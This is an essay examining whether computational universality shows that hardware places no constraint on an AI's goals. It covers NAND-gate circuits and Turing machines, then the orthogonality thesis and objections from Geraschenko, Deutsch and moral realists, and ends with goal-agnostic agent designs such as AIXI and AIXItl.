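# Computational universality as an argument that hardware places no constraint on an AI's goals

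## Logic gates, universal machines and goals

A computationally universal machine can run any program that any other machine can run, given enough memory and time. Ordinary digital computers are universal up to the limit of their memory. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people argue that because a computer runs whatever program someone loads into it, its hardware puts no constraint on what an AI might pursue. They conclude that a machine of any level of ability could have any goal that a program can express.

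That inference joins a claim from computer science with one from the theory of agents (systems that take in information and choose actions). The first, hardware neutrality, is that the physical computing parts do not themselves exclude any program that fits in memory. The second, the existence claim, is that some program combines a given goal with a given level of ability.

### Gates

A logic gate is a device with one or more input wires and an output wire. Each wire carries one of two signals, 0 or 1, which stand for false and true. In an electronic gate, a voltage above a certain level counts as 1 and a voltage below a certain level counts as 0. The NAND gate (short for "not and") outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise.

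| a | b | NAND(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The computer scientist Boaz Barak builds the other basic gates from NAND in *Defining computation*, a chapter of his online textbook. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is a NAND with the same signal fed into both inputs, so NOT(a) = NAND(a, a). AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, is a NAND followed by a NOT, because the two negations cancel. OR outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. By De Morgan's law, "a or b" is true exactly when "not a and not b" is false, so OR(a, b) = NAND(NAND(a, a), NAND(b, b)). NOT therefore takes one NAND gate, AND takes two and OR takes three.

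Four NAND gates can also compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If u = NAND(a, b), v = NAND(a, u) and w = NAND(b, u), then NAND(v, w) is the XOR of a and b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0, then u is 1, v is 0, w is 1, and the output is 1.

You can build a circuit for any function from its table, which has one row for each combination of inputs. For each row that should give 1, you build a small circuit of ANDs and NOTs that outputs 1 on that row alone, then join these circuits with ORs. (If no row should give 1, the circuit "a and not a" works.) Barak's example is a function of four bits that outputs 1 when all four are equal. Only two rows qualify, 0000 and 1111, and the circuit needs four NOTs, six ANDs and one OR, or 19 NAND gates by the gate counts above. The textbook, *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019), proves that every finite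 function, meaning one with a fixed number of input bits and a fixed number of output bits, has a circuit. Some of these circuits are enormous, since each extra input doubles the number of rows.

Logicians call this property of a set of gates functional completeness. NAND has it on its own, but AND and OR together do not, because no circuit built only from them can compute NOT. Changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes such a circuit's output from 1 to 0, as NOT requires.

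Logic gates don't have to be made of silicon. Barak describes a NAND gate made of pipes, in which each bit is a pair of pipes and a marble rolls down either the "0 pipe" or the "1 pipe". Engineers have also made gates from vacuum tubes and DNA molecules. A simple artificial neuron can also act as a NAND gate. One example is a threshold gate, which Barak offers as a rough model of a nerve cell. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least a set threshold. If both weights and the threshold are −1, the gate computes NAND.

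### Memory and the universal machine

A circuit of this kind has a fixed number of input wires, so it can handle inputs of only one length. Schoolchildren learn one method of multiplication that works for numbers of any length, but a circuit designer needs a new circuit for each length. Functional completeness covers only finite tables, so "NAND is universal" does not imply "this machine can run any program", though people sometimes infer the second from the first. Barak remarks that the usual term for the stronger property, "Turing complete", does not apply to a fixed circuit.

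Adding memory and repetition removes this limitation, and the standard model of a machine with both is the Turing machine. The mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936 after considering how a person calculates with pencil and paper. *Loops and infinity*, another chapter of Barak's textbook, describes a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that hold one symbol each. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the current cell. A table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the current state, which symbol to write, whether to move left, move right, stay or halt, and which state comes next.

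Suppose a machine has to find out whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". The machine starts in "even" at the left end and moves right, changing state whenever it reads a 1. At the first blank cell it writes 0 if it is in "even" and 1 if it is in "odd", then halts. With two states and three possible symbols (0, 1 and blank), the table has six rules, which work for a string of any length.

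A Turing machine's table of rules is a finite function, so a circuit of NAND gates can compute it. Two NAND gates, each with its output wired to an input of the other, can also store a bit until a new signal changes it. With enough NAND gates, a designer can therefore build everything a Turing machine requires except the endless tape.

Each Turing machine still does only one job, because its rules are its program. Turing got round this by treating the rules as data. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the opening of the relevant part of his paper, where he introduces "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". Someone writes the rules of another machine onto the tape, next to that machine's input. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, carries it out on the input, and looks up the next. Its own program is fixed and only carries out other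 programs. Laptops and smartphones are physical versions of such a machine, as the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2022) explains in *Will AI Succeed?*, and installing an app amounts to writing a new program on the tape.

A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right answer on every input. Some functions are not computable. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. So a universal machine can run every program, but some well-defined tasks cannot be done by any program.

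The usual justification for defining "computable" by a single imaginary device is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. In the common formulation recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A method is "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions that a clerk could follow without insight. Nobody can prove the thesis as a theorem, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one. The evidence for it is that very different ways of formalizing the idea, including Church's lambda calculus and modern languages such as Python and C, have all picked out the same functions.

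The encyclopedia also warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. The thesis is about methods that someone can spell out step by step, and it does not settle whether thinking is such a method. Rapaport believes that it probably is, and writes that if cognition is computable, a program for a Turing machine can express every aspect of it.

**A real computer is universal only up to the limit of its memory** and, in practice, of how long its owner will wait. In the survey *What Is a Computer?*, Rapaport (2018) quotes the logician Stephen Kleene on two ways in which a Turing machine is idealised. It never makes an error, and it never runs out of tape. Rapaport does not think the second is very serious in principle, because any computation that finishes uses only finitely many cells of tape and an owner can always add more. But he also cites perfect chess, for which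 an algorithm exists that might need more cells than the universe could hold. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has room for about 128 billion bits, and a program that needs more must use slower storage or fail.

The textbook *Models of Computation* shows that if a machine with S bits of storage computes a function in T steps, then some circuit computes the same function using at most a constant times S × T gates. A universal machine with bounded memory and time is therefore equivalent to a very large finite circuit.

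### Goals, policies and capability

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, describes final goals as the ultimate objectives an agent aims at. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else. For example, most people who file a tax return do so to stay out of trouble. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives deliberately odd examples of final goals an artificial agent might have, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible.

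A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of inputs. Capability, or intelligence, connects the agent's preferences to its behaviour. Bostrom takes it to be skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

Bostrom uses "intelligent" in a thin sense that covers skill at planning but not wisdom, kindness or good judgment about which ends are worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning. Bostrom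 prefers the thin sense because he is asking what different kinds of system would do, and a system that lacked good judgment entirely could still have great power over the world.

A goal can be written as a program. For example, suppose an agent controls two lamps, each with its own switch, and its final goal is that exactly one lamp is lit. Each outcome is a pair of bits, one for the left lamp and one for the right, with 1 meaning "lit". The utility function assigns 1 to the outcomes 10 and 01, and 0 to 00 and 11. This is the truth table of XOR, so four NAND gates are enough to compute the utility.

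Suppose both lamps are dark. The program predicts the outcome of each available action and passes each prediction to the scoring circuit.

| Action | Predicted outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 00 | 0 |
| Press left | 10 | 1 |
| Press right | 01 | 1 |
| Press both | 11 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the one nearer the top, so it presses the left switch. Across all starting positions, its policy is to press the left switch if the lamps match and wait if they differ. An agent whose goal was to light the left lamp would make the same first move, so that move alone does not reveal which of the two goals an agent has. If both lamps start lit, however, the agent that wants exactly one lit presses the left switch, while the other waits.

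Now suppose the wires are crossed, so that the left switch works both lamps. The program's predictions do not allow for this. It presses left and both lamps come on, then presses left again and both go off, and it repeats this indefinitely. Its goal has not changed, and the four gates still score every outcome correctly. Its capability in this room is low because its predictions are poor. A more capable agent with the same goal would notice the pattern and try the right switch. To do so, it must use past inputs as well as the present state of the lamps, which is why the definition of a policy refers to histories.

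Bostrom's paperclip goal has the same form on a larger scale. The scoring program would count the paperclips in each predicted future, which requires a format for describing futures and a test for what counts as a paperclip in a description.

### The orthogonality thesis and the opposing intuition

Universality is supposed to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom, who allows some exceptions, pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent.

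People like to think that intelligence brings wisdom and benevolence in humans, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes. Their expectations of machines often start from the hardware instead. They reason that a computer consists of logic from the gates up, so an intelligent computer must behave logically, and nothing that behaved logically would devote itself to counting sand. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, a reader's question on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, expresses this expectation directly (Yudkowsky and Soares answer no). The journalist Alan Burdick, whom Rapaport quotes at the start of *Will AI Succeed?*, noticed a milder version in people's readiness to believe that machines are more objective than we are simply because they are machines.

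## The argument from universality, premise by premise

### A working gate and a bad trader

A single logic gate is enough to show that correct logic in the hardware does not guarantee sensible behaviour. Suppose an agent owns one of three trinkets, A, B or C, and sometimes gets to choose between two of them. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can represent these circular preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

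We can build the agent by giving each pair a two-bit code and letting an output of 1 mean "take the first letter". The table compares it with an agent that has an ordinary ranking: A first, then B, then C.

| Pair | Code | Circular agent takes | Output | Consistent agent takes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 00 | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| BC | 01 | B | 1 | B | 1 |
| AC | 10 | C | 0 | A | 1 |

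The circular agent's output is always the opposite of the first bit, so one NAND gate with that bit on both input wires computes it. The consistent agent must output 1 for all three pairs. One NAND gate with the first bit on one input wire and the second bit on the other does this, because a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and the code 11 never occurs here. A circuit that also output 1 for 11 would take two NAND gates, one to reverse a bit and one to combine the bit with its opposite. The two agents can therefore run on identical gates and differ only in the wiring.

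Two possible choices for each of three pairs make eight patterns of choice. Six of them match the six ways of ranking three things, and the other two are circular. Functional completeness guarantees a circuit for every one of the eight. (The circular pattern not shown in the table doesn't even need a gate, since its output is just the first bit.)

Now suppose the circular agent holds A, has a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap a trinket for one it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and A for B, at the same price. After three swaps the agent has A again and 97 cents. It can afford 33 such rounds and one more swap, which leaves it with C and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump. The consistent agent, if it starts with C, pays at most two cents to reach A and then refuses every further offer.

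The gate gave the right output on all hundred swaps, so better gates would not have saved the agent any money. A version with memory might detect that it keeps getting its own trinket back and refuse to trade, but a programmer would have to add the memory and the rule for using it.

Alan Turing introduced terms for this in 1950, when he considered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false output, and an output can be false only if someone has attached a meaning to it. A machine in perfect order can still make errors of conclusion. It might repeatedly type "0 = 1", or it might generalise from past cases by a reasonable method and sometimes get the wrong answer, as people do. Turing thought that philosophers who call machines infallible have in mind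 an abstract machine, which by definition never breaks down, and wrongly infer that its conclusions are never false.

He also described a case in which a program would get sums wrong on purpose. In his imitation game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Flawless arithmetic would reveal the machine, so a well-designed program would make the sort of mistakes a person makes. These errors would serve the program's purpose, and the circuits running it would be working correctly.

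The money pump is more like an error of conclusion than a hardware fault. The gate turns voltages into voltages, and we gave one of those voltages the meaning "take the first letter".

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, extended the point to minds in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He distinguished the level at which a system's parts operate from the level at which we describe its beliefs. A computer instructed to print false sentences is working correctly when it prints them. Similarly, a brain can hold irrational beliefs while its neurons work correctly. On this view, anyone who infers that an intelligent computer must be rational because its circuits are logical has confused the two levels.

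### What the premises deliver

Universality therefore refutes the idea that logical parts make a logical agent. People also use it more ambitiously, to support the orthogonality thesis. Their argument is roughly as follows, where G is a final goal and C is a level of capability.

1. The hardware runs any program that fits in its memory.
2. An agent with goal G and capability C is a program that fits in memory.
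3. So the hardware does not exclude the combination of G and C.

The premise about hardware follows from universality. The premise about agents assumes that pursuing a goal skilfully is a kind of computation, which some philosophers dispute. Even if we grant this, the word "is" makes the premise ambiguous. It could mean that anything with goal G and capability C would be a program, just as "a unicorn is an animal with a horn" is true by definition but isn't evidence that unicorns exist. Or it could mean that there is such a program. The argument needs the second reading to show that the program exists, but that reading already assumes it does.

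Let P(G, C) be the set of programs that fit in memory and pursue goal G with capability C. Universality implies that the hardware runs every program in P(G, C). This would be true even if the set were empty, because there would be no program for the hardware to fail to run. Universality therefore doesn't establish the existence claim, which is that the set has at least one member.

Applying the same form of argument to the halting problem shows how little it establishes. A universal machine can run any program, and a perfect halting predictor would be a program, so the hardware does not rule one out. This conclusion is correct in the sense that the obstacle is not in the hardware, but no such predictor can exist because the program is logically impossible.

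A theorem that no program with capability C has goal G would be equally compatible with universality. Universality would make such a theorem stronger, because universal machines can all run one another's programs, so a builder could not get around the result by switching to a different kind of chip.

Functional completeness closes the gap in practice only for agents with few possible input histories. If an agent can face only finitely many histories, its policy is a finite table, and every finite table has a circuit, including the table for the policy that best serves G. The table for the agent with the two lamps has four rows. But an agent that reads just 100 bits before it acts needs a table with 2^100 rows, more than 10^30, which would not fit in any real memory. A capable agent of realistic size has to work out good actions as it goes along, so the argument needs a compact program that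 does this for G. Several known agent designs do this for any goal supplied to them, and they provide the existence proof that universality does not.

### The moral realist's objection

The argument is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks that logic gates make a machine rational, but it doesn't answer some moral realists. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. Many accept that a clever agent could know this and not care. But some hold that a capable enough reasoner would discover the moral facts, much as it would discover the facts of chemistry, and would be moved by them to give up on paperclips.

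Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky edited, describes a strong form of this view. It calls the view "universalist moral internalism", the position that what is right must, by definition, motivate anyone who understands it. The entry also lists ways a believer can respond to the paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only goal is Bostrom's paperclip goal. The believer can refuse to call the agent intelligent, even if it builds structures around stars to collect their energy. Or the believer can say that it doesn't truly understand "right", even if it predicts everything humans will say on the subject. Both responses change how we describe the agent but leave its abilities the same.

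A believer can also say that an agent devoted to paperclips must have a real defect that would make its predictions or plans worse. This substantive claim about programs implies that P(G, C) is empty when G is paperclips and C is high enough. A person can hold it while accepting everything that computer scientists say about gates, because if good reasoning leads to good values, it would presumably do so on any hardware. To refute the claim, someone has to produce a capable program with that goal or explain why such a goal need not interfere with reasoning.

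### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

We can also test the argument by checking whether the same reasoning would establish something absurd. If we replace "has goal G" with "believes that 2 + 2 = 5", the premises become that the hardware runs any program and that a mind with capability C and this belief is a program. The conclusion is then that the hardware does not exclude such a mind.

Anyone can write a program that prints "2 + 2 = 5", but it is much harder to see how a superb engineer could believe it. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a thousand gives 0 = 1,000. An agent that applied this belief wherever it was relevant could "prove" that a bridge needs no steel, and also that it needs a thousand tonnes. To remain competent, it would need extra machinery to keep the belief out of its calculations, and we might then doubt that it really held the belief.

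The Arbital entry raises this objection against its own case and examines the arguments for orthogonality one at a time. Some are weak, including one that appeals to the number of possible minds. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, so a claim of the form "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. But the same reasoning applies to the property of believing that 2 + 2 = 5. The entry concedes that for someone who isn't already convinced, the argument supports at most an "ultraweak" thesis, that some possible mind may want paperclips. That mind might be feeble, need a very contorted design, or be very unlikely ever to exist.

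A simple argument from causes has the same problem. When a mind ranks curing cancer above making paperclips, something inside it produces that ranking, and a designer could have built that part differently. But the same is true of the part of a calculator that produces the answer 4.

The entry's better replies depend on the difference between ranking outcomes and predicting them. An agent can work out how many paperclips a plan would produce without deciding whether paperclips are worth having. We could do the same if aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip. A designer could replace the lamp agent's scoring circuit without changing any of the predictions made in its prediction step. But an adder that gave 2 + 2 = 5 would make the agent wrong about anything it had to count. As the entry puts it, physics contains no tiny "better than" relation among the quarks, so a designer can change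 an agent's rankings without making its understanding of physics less accurate.

Similarly, a paperclip maximizer doesn't need curiosity to be a good scientist. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips in the long run, an agent at least as good at planning as we are will see that and study it. No one has a comparable explanation of how an agent with broken arithmetic could do just as well as one whose arithmetic works.

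The entry also discusses an agent that thinks the sky is green. If the agent is fairly sure of this but knows the sky might be blue, it has a reason to check its sensors and change its mind if necessary. It has this reason even though it now thinks a future version of itself that believed the sky was blue would be wrong, which might seem like a reason to protect its belief. No sensor reading gives a paperclip maximizer a similar reason to stop wanting paperclips. This comparison leaves open whether a goal would survive everything else an agent might think about itself.

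These replies are convincing as far as arithmetic goes, and they show why a strange goal need not do the same damage as a false belief. But none of them follows from universality. They all depend on a designer being able to separate the part of an agent that predicts from the part that ranks outcomes, and a realist who expects capable reasoners to converge will question whether that is possible.

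Circular preferences harm an agent even when all its beliefs are true. The agent in the money pump would have gone broke even if it had known exactly which trinket it would receive. So a strange property is not necessarily harmless just because it belongs to an agent's preferences rather than its beliefs.

### Geraschenko's charge and Yudkowsky's replies

The mathematician Anton Geraschenko (2016) commented on the Arbital entry in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*. He used circular preferences to argue more broadly that people defend the orthogonality thesis in a "true-but-useless" sense and then rely on it in a "useful-but-implausible" sense, perhaps without noticing the switch.

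To bring out the problem he listed five kinds of agent and asked whether arbitrarily powerful examples of each could exist:

- agents with circular preferences
- agents that want to maximise paperclips
- agents that want to maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things and that does not exist
- agents that cannot reflect on themselves
- agents whose values match humanity's

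Supporters of the thesis had told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count because they aren't goals in the relevant sense. He asked what else that sense might exclude. If "any goal" means any goal that our present understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, he thought the thesis was probably false, since a powerful agent would very likely come to understand things that rule out more goals. He gave symmetry as an example. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. Either way, he wanted people to work on finding out which goals are possible.

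Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see why the circular case mattered. As far as he knew, every argument that depends on orthogonality still works if we exclude circular preferences, because a paperclip maximizer and a friendly agent should both still exist. He thought that if the sheer number of possible minds also seems to support circular agents, then that number is only a crude guide to intuition. He gave the same answer for paperclips and phlogiston. He allowed that powerful agents that can't reflect might exist in theory, but doubted that many AIs would be like that in the long run.

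Geraschenko said that this was his point. He had picked circular preferences as an example that the number of possible minds seems to support but that fails for another reason. He compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. The same objection applies to the figure in the Arbital entry. A million bits can also encode 2^1,000,000 whole numbers, so the claim that one of them has two prime factorisations has that many "chances" to be true, but Euclid's successors proved that every one of them fails. Counting candidates is only useful if nothing rules them all out together, and Geraschenko thought there was probably a theorem linking high cognitive power to some restriction on goals.

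In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the argument from numbers would prove far too much if treated as conclusive. It was one of the weakest of the six arguments then on the page. He valued it because many people start by asking what "the AI" will want, as though there were only one. It helps them notice how easily a claim about all AIs could be false and a claim about at least one could be true.

Geraschenko agreed that it is unreasonable to expect all AIs to end up with the same goals. But he pointed out that someone can believe this and still reject orthogonality, since there are many positions between "one possible goal" and "any goal". He also observed that an agent might try hard to keep its preferences and become weaker as a result, as could happen with circular preferences.

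The charge succeeds almost completely against the argument from universality. Hardware neutrality is true, and its one real use is to correct people who expect logic gates to make a machine rational. But it doesn't settle whether a very capable program with a bad goal is possible, which is what someone worried about a future AI wants to know. Anyone who cites universality to support the stronger claim that such a program is possible has made the switch that Geraschenko described.

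The charge is weaker against Yudkowsky's own position. He can exclude circular preferences without making the thesis a tautology, because we can check for circularity before we know anything about an agent's power, as we can with the trinkets by looking at the table. A claim about every non-circular goal is still substantive, and it could turn out to be false. Geraschenko was right that there may be more exclusions to find. But he gave no example of one that applies to the goal of making paperclips, so his comments expose a gap in the early arguments but don't refute the thesis.

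### Deutsch's use of universality

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, starts from universality and reaches a very different view of machine values. In a 2012 essay, published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he first argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) must be possible. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as you like. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does.

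Unlike the argument about G and C, this one shows that a program exists, because Deutsch has a working example to copy. If he is right about physics, then for every combination of goals and abilities that any human has ever had, there is a program with the same combination. These combinations vary widely and include those of some very able people with terrible aims. But the argument does not show that there is a program for a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips, since there has never been one to imitate.

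Deutsch distinguishes between a program existing and our having it. In the 2023 dialogue *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him to spell out the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that engineers won't get to AGI just by building a universal machine. Deutsch agreed and said that the hard part is creating the knowledge to write the program.

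Deutsch has also drawn a conclusion about ability, arguing in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans and AIs will always be equal in every sense that matters because human minds are already universal. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he makes the claim more carefully, saying that a human brain can think anything that an AGI can, subject to limits of speed and memory, which technology can even out.

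In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) objected that, by the reasoning of the earlier version, he could not possibly lose a game of chess to Magnus Carlsen. The anonymous commenter he was arguing with protested that this was not Deutsch's argument, and Häggström's version does leave out the qualification about speed and memory. But the qualification doesn't account for his example, since he and Carlsen have brains of the same general type, with roughly similar speed and memory, and Carlsen plays much better. We can't infer what a machine or a brain can do with the program it has from what it could do with the right one.

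Deutsch thinks that a truly general intelligence cannot have a fixed goal, because goals are ideas like any others, which a thinker creates, criticises and improves. A chess program only searches for a route to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move, or to invent a new game. Deutsch expects that confining a creative mind to a single goal would make it worse at dealing with unforeseen problems. This is why, in the 2012 essay, he says "That's not the problem" in response to people who want to stop AGIs from adopting the theory that the universe should become paperclips.

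This part of the argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. None of it follows from universality, since the chess program and the AGI would run on the same computer. Deutsch adds that nobody can say in advance which ideas a thinker will need.

Pinker pressed Deutsch on this step in the conversation with Walker. He followed Hume in treating a system's goals as independent of its intelligence, and asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call an obedient system general, because creativity and obedience are incompatible. He gave the example of someone in 1900 who wanted to know how to produce plentiful electricity a century later. Nobody then would have looked for the answer in the uranium atom, so a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

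Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unlimited access to ideas, and asked why its goals had to be unlimited as well. Deutsch replied that the machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values it could change in order to choose. Otherwise, he argued, it would eventually reach a dead end.

The reply doesn't answer the question, because steam and solar energy are means of producing electricity, so the example shows flexibility only about instrumental goals. A machine whose fixed final goal was plentiful electricity could rank energy sources by their likely yield, drop one when new evidence counted against it, and adopt uranium as soon as it learned about radioactivity. Deutsch may have a case against machines with a fixed list of permitted ideas, but to rule out a fixed final goal he would have to show that the goal itself hinders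 discovery, which the electricity example doesn't do.

His definition of "general" doesn't support the argument either. If a machine with a fixed goal could design power stations and outplan governments, it would matter little whether we called it an AGI.

Deutsch writes that AGIs could be as dangerous as humans are, and he expects some of them to be criminals, so he differs from the realist who expects intelligence to produce goodness. He hopes to prevent disaster by giving AGIs rights and a place in society, much as we bring up children. He does rule out a creative mind that can never revise its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. If he could prove that, it would be a restriction of the sort Geraschenko expected someone to find, and it would apply even to machines that can run any program.

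## Agent designs that accept any goal

One way to prove the existence claim for many goals at once is to describe a program that takes a goal as input and show that it works well whatever the goal is. Some writers call such a program "goal-complete", by analogy with "Turing-complete".

### A planner in four rooms

The simplest program of this kind works like the agent with the two lamps, except that it scores whole policies instead of single actions. Suppose a robot starts in the hall of a building and at each step tries the left or right door. From the hall, left leads to the kitchen and right to the office. From the kitchen, left leads to the store and right back to the hall. From the office, left leads to the kitchen, but the right door is locked, so trying it leaves the robot in the office. The robot has two steps, and nothing in the building is random, so a policy is a sequence of two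 door choices.

We can give the program either of two utility tables. One scores a room by the number of paperclips the robot can make there in one step: 9 in the store, 4 in the office, 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The other scores it by the cups of tea the robot can serve there: 5 in the kitchen, 3 in the office and 0 elsewhere.

| Moves | Predicted route | Paperclips | Cups of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
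| Left, left | kitchen, store | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Left, right | kitchen, hall | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Right, left | office, kitchen | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Right, right | office, office | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

With the paperclip table the robot goes left twice, and with the tea table it goes right and then left. Both versions look ahead. The paperclip version starts in the kitchen for 1 point, instead of the office for 4, because the kitchen leads to the store. The tea version starts in the office, although the kitchen would score more at once, because it can then serve in both rooms. Both versions predict the same routes and do the same amount of arithmetic, and they differ only in the stored table.

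Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for agents with a separate utility function, because a programmer can replace that function with any other. He adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no such separate function.

The general version of the planner comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. If a world's rules are known and computable, and the agent has finitely many possible inputs, actions and steps, a program can find the best policy by checking every one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers this problem trivial because the agent is assumed to know the rules already. We typed the floor plan into our robot, but an agent would have to work it out for itself to count as highly capable.

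### AIXI

Hutter's answer is an ideal agent called AIXI (the name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi). At each step it takes an action, a, and receives an input, x. Part of the input is a number, r, called the reward. At step k, the formula for its next action is:

```
argmax   Σ    max     Σ    ...   max    Σ    (r_k + ... + r_m)  ×   Σ   2^(−ℓ(q))
 a_k    x_k  a_k+1  x_k+1        a_m   x_m                          q
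```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a fixed universal machine and represents a guess about how the world works. Given the agent's actions, it prints the inputs the agent would receive. The sum covers only programs that reproduce every input so far and then print the future inputs under consideration. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight in the sum. This weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

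The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step to the last step, m. Each Σ over an x adds up the results for all possible inputs, in proportion to their weight, and each max picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent sees each input before it acts again. The argmax returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives an actual input, and repeats the calculation.

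Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and the agent looks one step ahead. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4, right scores 1 × 3 = 3, and the agent presses left. If it gets no reward, that rules out the shorter program, and the agent presses right next time.

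In AIXI's formula, only the rewards specify the goal. A designer could connect the reward to a count of paperclips made or cups of tea served. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a more general agent that can maximise any utility function of its history of actions and observations, with AIXI as the special case in which the utility is the reward.

The predictive half of the formula doesn't depend on the goal. Hutter reports a theorem by Ray Solomonoff for the simpler case of an observer who predicts a sequence of bits without acting. The theorem limits the total squared error of the predictions, however long the sequence, to about 0.35 times the number of bits in the shortest description of the rules that generate it, plus a constant. If that description is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant.

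But no computer can run AIXI. Its formula sums over infinitely many programs, and to know which ones belong in the sum you would have to know whether each will ever print the required inputs, which is the halting problem again. A computer can improve its estimate of the sum as more programs produce their output, but it can't tell how far off the estimate is. AIXI is therefore a definition rather than a program, so it can't by itself establish the existence claim, which is about programs.

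### AIXItl and the Gödel machine

Hutter's AIXItl is computable because it considers only agent programs of at most l bits that use at most t computing steps per action. Each candidate outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn.

1. Before acting, it goes through every string of bits of a chosen length and picks out the valid proofs that some candidate never claims more than it can expect to earn. It keeps those candidates.
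2. It runs every remaining candidate on the history so far. A candidate that hasn't answered after t computing steps gets a claim of 0.
3. It takes the action proposed by the candidate with the highest claim, waits for the next input, and returns to step 2.

The proofs keep a bad candidate from being selected on an inflated estimate of its prospects. Choosing each action takes on the order of t × 2^l computing steps. If l is 100, there are about 10^30 candidates. With t at a million, a computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action, nearly three times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only enough for about twelve characters of text, and every further bit doubles the time. The search for proofs would take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually longer than the program.

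AIXItl also keeps each candidate's unfinished work between actions. At one bit per candidate, 10^30 candidates would need about 10^19 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. AIXItl is a program, but at any useful setting it doesn't meet the condition of fitting in memory.

Hutter proves that, whatever the rewards are for, AIXItl does at least as well as every candidate within its limits, judged by the claims that candidates can prove. This measure gives no credit to a program that acts well but can't justify its actions with a provable estimate. AIXItl also chooses only among programs of up to l bits, so if none of them were any good at making paperclips, it might not be either. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as the limits grow. The design therefore counts heavily against the view that a bad goal must weaken a reasoner however much computing power it has, but much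 less against the view that a bad goal weakens every reasoner small enough to build.

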